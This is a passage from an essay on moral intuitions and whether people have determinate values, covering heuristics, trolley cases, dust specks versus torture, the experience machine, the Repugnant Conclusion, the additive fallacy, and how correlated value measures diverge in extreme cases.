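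Sunstein concedes much of this. He admits that a utilitarian can call other people's principles heuristics for producing happiness, and that an opponent can call utilitarianism a heuristic that usually agrees with morality but sometimes goes badly wrong. He therefore relies on the weaker standard that a law's consequences matter, other things being equal. The legal scholar Matthew Adler replied that this standard is too weak. Someone can agree that consequences matter, believe that proportionate punishment matters more, and set the penalty that Sunstein considers a mistake. Sunstein needs consequences to outweigh such principles, which his opponents deny.

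Koehler and Gershoff also rejected his reading of their own experiment. When an airbag kills someone who would have survived the crash, it may destroy the family's trust in manufacturers and safety agencies and leave people feeling less secure. If people care about that trust and security, their choice may be reasonable, because they accepted extra risk to protect something that an observer who counts only deaths leaves out.

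A better test is whether people would reject the influence on their judgement if they knew about it. In an interview in Voorhoeve (2009), *Can We Trust Our Intuitions?*, Kahneman describes a study of compensation for a man shot in the arm during a robbery. Some people read that the robbery took place in the man's usual grocery store, and others that it took place in an unfamiliar store he went to because his usual one was closed. The median awards differed by $100,000. Further research found that people don't think which store he was in is a good reason to award more. The people who set the awards therefore made a mistake by their own standards, and we can say so without settling any dispute between moral theories.

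This test can give different results for different people. In commenting on Sunstein, the psychologists David Pizarro and Eric Uhlmann described a study in which managers judged an employee who had failed to post a package on time. Liberal and conservative managers both judged him more harshly when the consequences were severe. When the researchers asked them to consider how they would have reacted to mild consequences, the liberals reduced the punishment, but the conservatives thought it proper to punish according to the outcome. Only the liberals treated the outcome's influence on their judgement as an error, so the heuristics view can't by itself separate a person's values from their mistakes.

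### Exotic cases and reflective equilibrium

Philosophers often test moral principles with imagined cases about runaway trolleys. In the best-known case, a trolley will kill five people unless you throw a switch that sends it onto another track, where it will kill one. Most people would throw the switch. In the footbridge case, the only way to save the five is to push a stranger off a bridge into the trolley's path, and most people refuse.

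Sunstein doubts that any principle separates the trolley and footbridge cases. He thinks people apply a rule against throwing innocent people to their deaths. The rule is a very good one, but the footbridge case is designed to remove the reasons for it. He says the same about cases that involve shooting one innocent person to save twenty, or torturing a child because Martians will otherwise destroy the world. Kahneman and Tversky invented odd problems to show where intuitions fail. In Sunstein's view, some moral philosophers have invented similar problems without intending to show this, and have treated the intuitive answers as reliable.

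He doesn't want people to abandon their rules, since someone who never kills the innocent will probably behave better than someone who makes exceptions. He doesn't reject reflective equilibrium either, since it already lets people revise their firmest judgements. He adds only that a judgement may be firm because it comes from a heuristic.

Peter Singer, a utilitarian, draws a stronger conclusion in *Intuitions, heuristics, and utilitarianism* (2005). He compares reflective equilibrium to a scientist's search for the theory that best fits the data, with moral judgements as the data. A scientist may discard a few outlying measurements, but a theory that fits hardly any of the data has failed. Singer argues that if many of our judgements come from heuristics that misfire, a good moral theory might fit them badly, so we should not test theories by how well they fit our judgements.

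Singer's objection works best against narrow reflective equilibrium. In the wide version, a person also considers evidence about where their judgements came from, and may give up many of them as a result. Singer could then reach his conclusion through reflective equilibrium, the method he rejects.

The strangeness of a case may also matter less than Sunstein suggests. In *Fanciful Examples*, Stoner and Swartwood argue that the usual objections to fanciful cases are really objections to misusing described cases, and that realistic cases can mislead in the same ways. For example, a description of an ordinary family quarrel may leave out more of what matters than a story about Martians does.

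### Why intuitions would fit familiar cases

So far the view assumes that intuitions are reliable in familiar situations. Peter Railton's *The Affective Dog and Its Rational Tale* (2014) offers an explanation. He describes feelings as part of a learning system. A person or an animal expects an action to turn out well or badly, compares the result with the expectation, and adjusts the next expectation. After many rounds, a situation can produce unease or confidence that reflects long experience, even if the person can't put any of it into words. A teacher with twenty years' practice may sense that a joke would hurt a particular pupil, and be right, without knowing what she noticed.

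On this account, an intuition need not be a crude rule, and may be more sensitive to the details of a situation than any principle the person could state. But its quality depends on the experience behind it. The teacher has told many jokes and seen many students react badly, but nobody has learned from similar experience about pushing strangers off bridges to stop trolleys. Some experience does carry over to new situations, since people know what it is like to be pushed and what sort of person pushes others.

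The psychologist and philosopher Joshua Greene uses a similar idea to argue for limiting our trust in intuition. In *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality* (2014), he compares the mind to a camera with automatic settings and a manual mode. The automatic settings are quick and work well for the scenes their designers had in mind, but manual mode works better in other conditions. Greene thinks our automatic moral reactions can become reliable only through the genes we inherit, our culture, or our own trial and error. If none of these has prepared us for a problem, he argues, it would be a "cognitive miracle" for our automatic reaction to be reliable, and we should rely more on conscious reasoning.

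Greene's test is more about whether people have faced a kind of problem before than about how strange the case is. Climate change is real but unfamiliar, because no earlier generation had to decide how much its fuel use should take account of strangers a century later. Bribery may be a familiar problem even when it happens in a fairy tale.

A long history doesn't guarantee a good answer either. Huemer (2008), in *Revisionary Intuitionism*, points out that natural selection favours accurate beliefs about where predators are, because those beliefs help animals avoid them. But with beliefs about what is worth wanting, it favours whatever leads to more descendants, such as devotion to one's own children and loyalty to one's own group, whether or not those beliefs are correct. Cultures have also trained people for generations to accept slavery. Greene's three kinds of training make an intuition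 good at whatever the training rewarded, and somebody still has to judge whether that was morally good.

### Torture and dust specks

The boldest use of the heuristics view is an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose proposal for extrapolating humanity's wishes appeared in the previous section. In 2007 he asked readers whether it would be worse for one person to be tortured for fifty years or for 3↑↑↑3 people each to get a barely noticeable speck of dust in the eye. That number is a tower of exponents containing 7,625,597,484,987 (3 to the power of 27) threes. Most people find it obvious that the torture is worse, but Yudkowsky thinks the specks are worse.

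He defends the principles behind this answer in *The “Intuitions” Behind “Utilitarianism”*. The argument runs as follows:

1. A speck in the eye is slightly bad.
2. If two people independently suffer the same harm, that is exactly twice as bad as if one does. How bad a harm is to one person doesn't depend on how many others suffer it.
3. No harm is so bad that it outweighs any number of smaller ones.
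4. So if a speck has badness s and the torture has badness T, then N specks are worse than the torture whenever N is greater than T/s. Whatever T/s is, 3↑↑↑3 is presumably greater.

Many people would reject the third step. Yudkowsky replies that if preventing torture had absolute priority over smaller goods, the smaller goods would never affect a decision, because every choice has some tiny chance of leading to or preventing something terrible. People don't live like this; for example, they sneeze without calling a doctor, even though there is a minute chance that the call would save their life.

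In a 2008 essay, *Circular Altruism*, he also gave an argument that doesn't measure badness. It starts with one person tortured for fifty years, then moves to a googol people (1 followed by a hundred zeros) each tortured for one second less, which is surely worse. The next step is a googol times as many people, each tortured for another second less. About 1.6 billion such steps reduce fifty years to a single second, and further steps can make the pain milder until only specks remain. If each outcome is worse than the one before, and "worse than" is transitive, the specks are worse than the torture. Anyone who disagrees must either find a step at which slightly milder suffering for a googol times as many people is no longer worse, or give up transitivity. The philosopher Larry Temkin has argued, partly because of such chains, that "better than" may not be transitive.

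Yudkowsky attributes the usual reaction to a failure to multiply. The feelings that a speck and a torture produce don't grow with the number of people affected. In experiments that suggest this, people will pay about the same to save 5,000 lives as 50,000. He adds that refusing every trade-off makes a person look trustworthy, so people learn to speak as if some values could never be traded off.

This explains why people would react as they do even if the specks were worse. But some people favour the specks for another reason. They deny the second step because, in their view, no single person with a speck in the eye has a serious complaint, and the total isn't terrible for anyone. They may be wrong, but they are rejecting multiplication as a way to get the right answer rather than failing to do it.

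### The intuitions behind the theory

Yudkowsky accepts that his own moral arguments rest on intuition, since "there is nothing else to argue from". He thinks we should use our reflective intuitions to correct the others. The philosopher Selim Berker objected in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (2009) that Greene and Singer's arguments rely on intuition too.

Greene and his colleagues found in 2001 that brain areas associated with emotion were more active when people considered cases like the footbridge than cases like the switch. In a later experiment, 31 per cent of people approved of pushing the man off the bridge by hand, while 63 per cent approved of dropping him through a trapdoor with a remote switch. Greene and Singer argued that we should discount our reluctance to push because it responds to physical closeness or force, which is morally irrelevant. Berker asked how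 they know that it is irrelevant. No brain scan or survey shows this, so they are relying on an intuition. Berker concluded that the moral case for discounting the reluctance rests entirely on this intuition and gets no support from the neuroscience. Greene and Singer also assume, without support from the experiments, that the intuition in favour of saving more people overlooks nothing important.

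Greene accepts that he needs a moral premise but thinks the experiments still matter. Suppose researchers find that juries give longer sentences to black defendants for the same crimes. The study doesn't prove that race is irrelevant to guilt, but everyone already believes that, and the study shows that juries are failing to act on it. The reply is good when the moral premise is that secure. The reply is weaker for personal force, because some people who learn that personal force influenced their judgment will decide that it should.

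Singer's example of a child drowning in a shallow pond shows how much our conclusions depend on which premises we choose. Huemer sets out three intuitions that most people share: it is seriously wrong to let the child drown to save your clothes, it isn't seriously wrong to give nothing to famine relief, and how conspicuous a person's suffering is makes no difference to whether you must help. If conspicuousness explains why we judge the pond and the famine differently, we can't easily keep all three. Singer gives up the second. A sceptic could say that the three seem about equally plausible and that we should suspend judgement.

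Huemer responds by giving less weight to the intuitions most exposed to bias. He believes in objective moral truths and thinks we know them through intuition, but he compares intuition to eyesight, which we correct for known illusions. An intuition deserves suspicion if culture, emotion, self-interest or natural selection would have given it to us whether or not it was true. The second intuition about famine, for example, serves people's self-interest by letting them keep their money. Huemer most trusts formal principles, such as the transitivity of "better than", because it is hard to see how these influences would have produced them. Sharon Street has argued that if evolution contaminated all our values, reflection only uses some contaminated judgements to assess others. Huemer can reply that some are much less contaminated.

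His method favours Yudkowsky's chain, which depends on a formal principle and conflicts with a strong emotional reaction to torture. But abstract principles can be overgeneralised too, as Baron's account would lead us to expect. People accept that two independent harms are exactly twice as bad as one after thinking of two broken legs or ten burnt houses, never of 3↑↑↑3 specks. The principle may also be a rule of thumb, and if so, the extreme case is as far outside its range as it is outside that of our feelings about torture. Someone who discounts the horror for that reason needs to explain why the arithmetic shouldn't be discounted as well.

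### Heuristics that serve no single quantity

Most of these arguments assume that a moral heuristic stands in for something else, such as total happiness or the archangel's answer. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, who argues that heuristics often work better than calculation, rejects this assumption in *Moral Satisficing* (2010). One of his examples is the rule "if there is a default, do nothing about it". A 2003 study put the share of potential organ donors at 99.98 per cent in Austria, where people counted as donors unless they opted out, and at 12 per cent in Germany, where they had to opt in. Germans and Austrians probably don't differ that much in how they value strangers' lives. They may be following the same rule in different surroundings, in which case we can't infer what they value from either figure.

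Gigerenzer holds that a heuristic is good or bad only relative to an environment and to people's goals there, which may be several. A rule of loyalty can help friends trust each other, protect a weak group and save time, and these benefits need not be measurable in a common unit. He also argues that maximisation is usually impossible in real life, because people can't foresee all the consequences of an act or compute the best choice. If so, we can't explain a rule as an easier substitute for that calculation, because nobody could carry it out.

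A defender of Hare can reply that a calculation may have a right answer even if no human can find it. Many chess positions, for example, have a best move that no player or computer can work out. But chess has a single aim, so this reply works less well against Gigerenzer's point about several goals. If honesty, loyalty and kindness have no common measure, the archangel can't work out how much of one to give up for another, even with unlimited knowledge.

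The claim that rules misfire doesn't require that they all serve a single quantity. Suppose you promised to water a neighbour's plants, and you keep watering them after the plants have died and the neighbour has moved away. You are serving none of the purposes for which people keep promises, however many there are. But a rule's purposes can also conflict, as when a dying patient asks a doctor whether there is any hope and the honest answer would be cruel. The doctor's rule of telling the truth has served both trust and kindness in the past, and knowing that it is a heuristic doesn't help her decide which of them to sacrifice now.

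## The view that reactions to extreme cases show what we value

A doctor who tells her patients the truth usually keeps their trust and avoids embarrassment later. Since honesty nearly always brings these benefits, she can't tell from her daily practice whether she values it for any other reason. She can find out more by imagining a patient who will die tonight, would be happier with a lie and could never discover it. If she still feels that lying would wrong him, she seems to value honesty for itself.

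Defenders of thought experiments think that a strong reaction to a bizarre case can be evidence of a value that is hard to detect in ordinary life because it comes mixed with others, rather than a misapplied rule of thumb. Nagel, in his essay for the London Review of Books, likewise assumes that moral intuitions are prima facie evidence of what is right and wrong, meaning that they count unless something defeats them. But he notes that some of our most powerful intuitions have several possible explanations, so defenders need a way to choose among those explanations.

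### Varying one factor at a time

Some philosophers compare pairs of moral cases that differ in only one respect, much as a gardener might test a fertiliser by giving it to one of two similar plants and treating them alike otherwise. Judith Jarvis Thomson describes a pair that people might use to test whether killing is worse than letting someone die. Alfred hates his wife and kills her by putting cleaning fluid in her coffee. Bert also hates his wife, but she puts cleaning fluid in her own coffee by mistake, and he withholds the antidote.

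The best-known pair comes from James Rachels, who was writing about euthanasia in 1975. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* recounts, Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to drown his cousin, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him there. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The two cases differ only in that Smith kills and Jones lets die.
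2. Smith's behaviour is no worse than Jones's.
3. If killing were in itself worse than letting die, Smith's behaviour would be worse.
4. So killing is not in itself worse than letting die.

Rachels concluded that if a typical killing is worse than a typical failure to save someone, something else must explain the difference, such as the killer's motive. Perrett defends the same reasoning in *Killing, letting die and the bare difference argument* (1996).

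One pair of cases is often not enough, because the two may differ in several ways at once, as the switch and footbridge cases do. The trapdoor version of the footbridge case removes the push, but you still need the man's body to stop the trolley. In 1985 Thomson discussed a version of the switch case in which the side track loops back towards the five, so the trolley would still reach them if the one person's body didn't stop it. She thought it was permissible to throw the switch even then, which suggests that needing someone's body is not enough to make an act wrong. In *Intricate Ethics* (2007), Frances Kamm recommends that philosophers compare their judgements about many such cases and look for a principle that explains the judgements, though she warns that the principle may surprise them.

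The cases are often strange because the factors usually occur together in real life. Huemer is wary of many intuitions about particular cases, but he gives a reason to take strange cases seriously. When people judge a general principle, they tend to think only of typical examples. Most would accept that if one event caused another, the second would not have happened without the first. But suppose two assassins, Lefty and Righty, fire at an informant at about the same time, and either shot would be enough to kill him. Lefty's bullet arrives first and kills him, but Righty's would have killed him anyway. Although hardly anyone has met such a situation, it is clear that Lefty's shot caused the death, and the principle no longer seems true.

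### The experience machine

Nozick used his machine against the claim that nothing matters in a life except how it feels from the inside. His argument has this form:

1. If only experience mattered, a life on the machine with the best possible experiences would be the best life, or equal best.
2. On reflection, we don't think that it would be.
3. So something besides experience matters to us.

The details of the experience machine case remove other reasons for refusing to plug in. Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, lets everyone else plug in too, so you needn't stay behind to look after them. If you can't think of enough good experiences, you can choose from a library based on other people's lives. In a 1989 version, friendly and trustworthy beings from another galaxy provide the machines, and a random device can supply uncertainty for those who would miss it. Nozick thought it irrelevant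 whether anyone could build such a machine, because he designed the example to isolate a single question.

He suggested that the refusal might show that we want to do things, such as write a novel, and not only have the experience of doing them. It might also show that we want to be a certain sort of person, since someone who has floated in a tank for years is neither brave nor cowardly, and that we want contact with a reality deeper than anything people can make.

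Nozick then imagined two more machines to test these suggestions. A "transformation machine" could first give you whatever character you wanted. If you still wouldn't plug into the experience machine, your character and your experiences can't be all that matters to you. A "result machine" could produce any effect on the world that you would have produced. If you would object to using that as well, you want more than to make a difference. Nozick tentatively concluded that we want to live our own lives, in contact with reality.

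Some people say they would plug into Nozick's experience machine. Nozick asked them to notice whether their first impulse was to refuse, and whether they changed their minds only because they reasoned that nothing but experience could matter. If so, they applied that theory to the case instead of using the case to test it. However, a first impulse to refuse doesn't have to come from valuing reality. A person may doubt that the machine would work as guaranteed, be attached to the life she already has, or dislike the thought of tanks and electrodes. Psychologists have tried to separate these explanations by changing the details of the case and asking people again.

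Nozick also gave a more ordinary example, in which a child grows up to be a contented artist. The critics and his friends only pretend to admire his work, his wife has secret affairs and his children detest him, but he never finds out. Few parents would wish such a life for a child, however pleasant it felt. The example involves no improbable technology, so the strangeness of the experience machine can't fully explain why people object to living in an illusion.

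Even so, refusing the machine shows only that contact with reality has some weight, and a utility function requires a specific weight. Another of Nozick's comparisons comes closer to measuring one. Two lives contain the same total happiness, but one gets steadily better and the other steadily worse. Most people prefer the improving life, and Nozick thinks they would give up some happiness to have it, though perhaps not a vast amount. In principle, we could find out how much the improvement is worth to someone by adding happiness to the declining life until she had no preference between the two. We would need further comparisons to learn whether she gives improvement the same weight in other cases.

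### The Repugnant Conclusion

Derek Parfit's best-known thought experiment challenges the total view, which holds that the better of two outcomes is the one with the greater sum of welfare. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he compared a population of at least ten billion people, all with a very high quality of life, with a much larger population whose members have lives barely worth living.

Suppose that zero represents a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it. If ten billion people have a welfare of 100 each, their total is one trillion. If 20 trillion people have a welfare of 0.1 each, their total is two trillion, so the total view ranks the second population higher. We could make the excellent lives even better, or the others even closer to zero, and a large enough population would still have the greater total. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion. As an argument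 against the total view, it goes as follows:

1. If the total view is right, then for any population of people with excellent lives, there could be a better one in which everyone's life is barely worth living.
2. No such population would be better.
3. So the total view is wrong.

The second step is our reaction, which is supposed to show that we care how well individual people live in a way that total well-being doesn't capture, and that no number of barely good lives makes up for losing all the excellent ones.

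When Yudkowsky compared torture with dust specks, he trusted the multiplication over the intuitive reaction. A defender of the total view can do the same, arguing that nobody can picture 20 trillion people. Readers may also imagine that the people in the larger population are miserable, although the description says their lives are worth living.

Huemer distinguishes two kinds of counterargument to an intuition. An "undercutting" defeater gives us a reason not to rely on the intuition, whereas a "rebutting" one gives us a reason to think it is false. If people recoil from the larger population only because they can't grasp its size, that explanation undercuts their reaction. It removes some of the evidence against the total view, but it isn't evidence that the larger population is better.

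Parfit discussed an argument that does provide such evidence. It starts with ten billion people at a welfare level of 100 and adds another ten billion at 10, who live elsewhere and affect nobody in the first group. The change adds lives worth living and harms no one, so it seems to make things no worse. The next step brings everyone to 60. This raises average welfare from 55 to 60 and removes the inequality, so it seems to make things better. It follows that 20 billion people at 60 are better than ten billion at 100. Repeating these steps with more people each time leads to an enormous population just above zero.

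This argument does not assume that more total welfare is always better. One of the formal principles that Huemer finds unusually trustworthy strengthens its first step: adding something valuable to a state of affairs makes it better if the addition creates nothing bad and removes no value. Someone who trusts the reaction to the final population has to reject a step, perhaps by saying that the inequality makes the first change bad, or deny that "better than" is transitive. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit looked for a theory that would avoid the Repugnant Conclusion without implying other conclusions that were just as hard to accept, and he admitted that he had not found one. So if the reaction reveals a value, people may also hold other values that contradict it.

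### Kagan's additive fallacy

Philosophers who vary one factor at a time usually want to draw a conclusion about other cases. Rachels, for instance, generalized from two murderous cousins to killing in general, including euthanasia. Shelly Kagan's *The additive fallacy* (1988) objects to this step. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kagan argued that the step assumes a factor that matters at all must make a difference in every pair of cases where only that factor varies. He thought this in turn assumes that we find out how good or bad an act is by adding up separate contributions from each factor.

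But factors may not combine by addition. Doubling a rectangle's width usually changes its area, but not if its height is zero. That exception doesn't show that width never affects area. Similarly, Smith and Jones may both be so wicked that it hardly matters which of them killed and which let die, even if the difference between killing and letting die matters a great deal in other cases.

It is easy to find a pair of cases that suggests the opposite. Suppose a man will keep $10,000 only if a stranger dies. In one version he poisons the stranger. In the other the stranger has swallowed poison by accident, and the man refuses to spend $10,000 on the antidote. Many people would judge the poisoning to be much worse. If Rachels's pair proves that killing is no worse than letting die, this pair seems to prove that it is worse, and both can't be true. In *Error Theories and Bare-Difference Methodology*,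 Hill concludes from a clash of this kind that at least one of the intuitions must be mistaken, and each side has an explanation of where the other went wrong. On Kagan's account, both intuitions may be correct, and the mistake is to generalise from either.

A factor can even reverse its effect. In *The Significance of Value Additivity*, Brown (2020) discusses an example inspired by Kant, in which happiness makes things better when a virtuous person has it and worse when a vicious person does. Suppose a happy virtuous person scores 10 and an unhappy one 4, while a happy vicious person scores −3 and an unhappy one 2. Happiness adds 6 for the virtuous person and subtracts 5 for the vicious one, so no single number represents its value.

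Some philosophers still defend addition. Schwarz, in *Is value additive?*, maintains that a thing's total goodness is always the sum of the goodness of its features, though he says the view seems unpopular. Brown argues that almost any assignment of values to whole outcomes is compatible with addition if we divide the outcomes into parts carefully and don't count anything twice. But this doesn't support Rachels's inference. In the example from Kant, we could make the scores add up by treating "happiness in a virtuous person" and "happiness in a vicious person" as separate parts with different values, but then we would have no reason to expect what we learned about the first to hold for the second.

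Users of the method can reply better by claiming less. If changing one factor changes our judgement of a case, then that factor matters to us in that case, however factors combine. Rachels needed more than this, because he observed no difference in one pair of cases and inferred that there was none anywhere. Nozick needed only to show that something besides experience matters to us in some case, so Kagan's objection damages his argument much less. Nor does the objection undermine the argument from the Repugnant Conclusion, because one counterexample refutes a principle that is supposed to hold for every population. It may even help opponents of the total view, who can say that the value of an extra life depends on what other lives there are.

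Philosophers can also vary the rest of a case, as Kamm does, to see whether a factor keeps its effect. But ten factors that can each be present or absent give 1,024 combinations, and there are more if the factors also vary in strength. Philosophers have to generalise from a small sample of these, and they have the least reason to assume that a factor works in extreme combinations as it does in ordinary cases.

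### Horror at two opposite futures

Some people recoil from both an extreme outcome and its opposite. In his 2018 essay *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life*, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander described this experience and took it as a sign that moral concepts formed in ordinary life break down in extreme situations. For example, he considered a form of utilitarianism that favours creating as many people as possible and another that opposes having children at all, and found both awful.

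A commenter whom others address as Paul drew the opposite conclusion. He asked why Alexander, if he had no real moral system, wouldn't just accept whichever of the two he thought of first. Paul thought that something must be producing Alexander's disgust, and that it was the moral system Alexander doubted he had.

Another commenter, gjm, replied that disgust can come from reactions that a person doesn't endorse. Someone may be much more upset by the killing of cute animals than of ugly ones, then decide on reflection that cuteness is irrelevant. She still has the reactions, but they aren't her moral judgements. Similarly, a person might be horrified by both futures and, after reflection, have no idea which is worse or whether either horror is justified.

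Paul is right that the horror needs an explanation, and that a person who cared about nothing would not feel it. But two separate aversions would explain it as well as a complete system would. Someone who hates the idea of exterminating everyone, and also hates the idea of filling the universe with meaningless lives, will recoil from both outcomes, but these aversions don't determine which she would choose. A person with a true utility function could feel the same horror if she ranked both outcomes very low, so horror at both is poor evidence for or against a true utility function.

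The reply from gjm shows only that horror at the end of all conscious life might be like a weakness for cute animals. Many people would stand by that horror however long they thought about it. In a later comment, someone claimed to have this judgement about both extermination and a universe of meaningless lives, and gjm readily believed it. Reactions that survive such scrutiny are considered judgements, and they show something about what the person values, even if she has no system that covers every case.

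When the discussion turned to what having a system would mean, gjm agreed that anyone who makes moral judgements has a "Real Moral Something", but said it might be impossible to predict a person's judgements except by presenting each question to their brain. Someone answered that a very complicated system is still a system. But gjm had also imagined rerunning a person's life from now until they answer, and getting a different answer each time because of irrelevant details. This is a stronger reason for doubt than complexity, because a system that is merely complicated would give the same answer whenever the relevant facts were the same.

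One commenter suggested, as a compromise, that your actual moral judgement is the verdict you would eventually reach given plenty of time and information, and that if you would never reach one, you judge the options to be incomparable. In reply, gjm said that being incomparable is different from being equally good. For example, two worlds might each contain many happy and many miserable people, with a higher proportion of happy people in the first. You may be sure that the first is better than the second, yet be unable to rank either against an empty world. If the empty world were exactly as good as each of them, they would be exactly as good as each other.

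By the end, gjm thought the two sides disagreed only about words, since both accepted that a person's morality might leave some questions unanswered. That shared point matters to anyone looking for a true utility function, because someone who ranks the first two worlds but can't compare the empty one with either violates the completeness axiom, so no utility function can represent her preferences.

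## The view that our values give no answer far from familiar cases

Someone who can't rank an empty world against a crowded one may not have thought about it for long enough. A more sceptical explanation is that she learned her values from cases where this question never arose, and what she learned doesn't contain an answer. On this view, several value systems fit all her judgements about familiar cases but disagree about strange ones, and nothing makes one of them, rather than the others, her own.

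### How people learn what "happy" means

Scott Alexander argues for this view in *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life*, starting with surveys of happiness. Scandinavian countries rank highest when people rate their lives from 0 to 10, but Latin American countries rank highest when people report how much positive emotion they feel. Australia does very well on rates of depression, and African countries lead on how meaningful people find their lives. The word "happiness" still means something, since everyone agrees that a millionaire with a loving family and plenty of time for surfing is happier than a prisoner in chronic pain.

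Alexander imagines a child who learns the word "happy" from examples like the millionaire and the prisoner. Satisfaction with life and positive emotion go together in these examples, so she can't learn from them whether "happy" refers to one, the other or a mixture. But she will still have an opinion if someone later asks her whether a contented Finn with few strong joys is happier than a joyful but less contented Costa Rican. Alexander suspects that this opinion depends on accidents of how she learned the word.

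Another child might learn from the same examples and reach the opposite opinion. On one child's scale Finland scores 5 and Costa Rica 4, while on the other's Costa Rica scores 5 and Finland 4.5. Both think Costa Rica is happier than North Korea. They could agree on 99.9 per cent of such comparisons and never discover that they have slightly different concepts of happiness.

Alexander thinks that people learn morality in a similar way. Utilitarians, religious believers and people who live by strict rules all approve of giving to charity and disapprove of robbing the poor. But in his caricature, utilitarians with unlimited power would fill the universe with rats on heroin, and believers would spend eternity singing hymns inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone. He compares these moralities to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area, several of which share a track from Balboa Park to West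 Oakland. After that, the Red Line goes to Richmond and the Green Line to Warm Springs, on the other side of the map. A passenger who stays on the shared track doesn't need to know which line she is on.

The comparison also explains how one person can dislike both destinations. If she has learned to follow the Red Line and the Green Line together, every route past West Oakland takes her away from one of them. She would then feel horror at both destinations, the reaction that Alexander's readers argued about.

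### Two different reasons for divergence

Alexander took his title from the pseudonymous writer Thrasymachus, who observed that people with strong arms usually have a strong grip, but the person with the strongest arms rarely has the strongest grip. This observation is about correlated measures, whereas the child's problem is that she doesn't know which measure her word refers to.

We can see how much correlated measures disagree by comparing two people picked at random. Let x be a person's satisfaction with life and y their positive emotion, both measured from the average in standard deviations (a standard deviation is a typical distance from the average). We assume x and y are jointly normal with correlation r.

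1. Let u be the difference between their x scores. The difference between their y scores is then ru + √(1 − r²)v, where v is independent of u and has the same spread.
2. If we plot u and v as a point on a plane, the point is equally likely to lie in any direction from the centre.
3. The order of the two people on x depends on which side of one line through the centre the point falls, and their order on y depends on which side of another line it falls. The angle between the lines is arccos(r).
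4. The orders are opposite if the point falls in either of the two wedges between the lines. These take up 2 arccos(r) of the full 2π radians, so the probability of opposite orders is arccos(r)/π.

If the two children's measures have a correlation of 0.9, they disagree on about 14 per cent of random pairs of lives, and with a correlation of 0.99 they disagree on 4.5 per cent. To agree on 99.9 per cent of random pairs, they would need a correlation of about 0.999995. A lower correlation could be enough in practice, because people mostly compare lives that differ a lot.

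Disagreements of this kind are mild, even among extreme cases. If the correlation is 0.9, someone 3 standard deviations above average in satisfaction will on average be 2.7 above average in positive emotion. The most satisfied person in a country is probably very joyful, though probably not the most joyful. Alexander doubted that the comparison with grip strength was right for morality, since a religious believer would find a universe of euphoric nerve tissue abominable rather than second best.

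The gap can be much larger when an agent chooses the outcome. Suppose the agent can bring about any combination of x and y for which x² + y² ≤ R². If it cares only about x, its best choice is (R, 0), which leaves y no better than average. The correlation r doesn't affect this choice, because r describes only which combinations were common in familiar cases, and the agent can now choose any combination within the circle.

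The result would be different if the new options followed the old pattern. If they filled the ellipse x² − 2rxy + y² ≤ (1 − r²)R², the choice with the most x would be (R, rR). With R = 100 and r = 0.9, the agent would get 90 of y along with 100 of x. If extreme options instead involved a trade-off, with r = −0.9, the agent would end up at (100, −90), which is very bad for anyone who cares about y. We can't infer from a close correlation in ordinary life which of these shapes the options will have.

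None of this makes anyone's values indeterminate. Someone who cares only about satisfaction can rank every point in the circle. The child's problem is that many functions fit the same data. Suppose that x and y were equal in every case she learned from. Then each case's score, wx + (1 − w)y, doesn't depend on the weight w, so her judgements about those cases can't determine w. But if she could choose any point in the circle, w = 1 would lead her to (R, 0), w = 1/2 to about (0.71R, 0.71R) and w = 0 to (0, R).

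Principal component analysis can supply a weight, but that weight depends on the choice of units. The method finds the weighted combination that accounts for as much of the variation in the data as possible. When two measures are expressed in standard deviations, it weights them equally, and with r = 0.9 the combination accounts for 95 per cent of the variation. But a standard deviation depends on which people the researchers surveyed, so surveying a different population would change how much one point of satisfaction counts against one point of joy. Someone who thinks that only joy matters also has no reason to accept equal weights.

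That leaves the claim that nothing makes one of the functions hers. Alexander's child does give an answer about Finland, so something in her brain already goes beyond the examples. A defender of true utility functions can say that this is her value even if she came to it by accident, just as English is her language even though she speaks it by accident. The sceptic has a better argument if she wouldn't stand by her answer. For example, she may lose interest in defending either choice after learning that hearing the examples in another order would have made her choose Costa Rica. If she learns this and still stands by Finland after careful thought, the case no longer supports the sceptic.

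### Theories that can't be completed

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, reached a similar position by looking at conflicts between moral intuitions. He calls it moral indefinability, the claim that no ethical theory gives acceptable answers to every dilemma while also being as simple, precise and free of arbitrary exceptions as we want it to be.

Many of his examples set small-scale judgements against large-scale ones. Killing children is terrible, but most people think it is fine not to have any, even when the two lead to roughly the same population. Yet human extinction seems terrible even if it happens only because people stop having children. Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion is another example, since each step towards it looks harmless. A theory could avoid such conflicts by using one set of principles when fewer than N lives are at stake and another set above that, but nobody could give a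 good reason for any particular N.

Ngo also argues from the vagueness of concepts. We have no exact definition of a table that separates tables from desks, benches and large flat rocks on stilts, and no exact definition of life that settles whether viruses and embryos are alive. Vagueness about tables is harmless, but we also lack exact criteria for contentment and boredom, which many people think matter morally. Someone who adopted a precise definition of welfare and tried to maximise it would look for borderline cases that scored very highly, such as a creature that met the definition of contentment but had little else in common with a contented person.

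Ngo would therefore accept a theory that sometimes gives no answer, or that endorses a vague claim while rejecting every way of making it precise. He still thinks utilitarianism points in a good direction, towards a world with lots of good things in it, and that we can move that way without going as far as possible. A reader of *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* goes further and answers "mu", a Zen reply that rejects the question, whenever both sides of an extreme dilemma are repugnant. That reader would rather keep the world within the range where our morality works. This is sensible advice for most people, but a government that must decide whether parents may select their embryos can't reject the question, because doing nothing also has consequences. It would need a rule for choosing between value systems that fit equally well.

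Moral indefinability is a weaker claim than it may appear, because a person could have a complete utility function that no simple theory describes. Ngo compares it to the claim that no simple theory specifies which foods he enjoys. But he presumably would enjoy some dishes and dislike others, including dishes he has never tried, and a very long list could record this. To show that a person's values are indeterminate, Ngo would need cases where even such a list has gaps. His examples of vagueness are better evidence of this than his examples of conflicting principles, since a person may be able to resolve a conflict by deciding which principle matters more to her.

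### Values that refer to nothing

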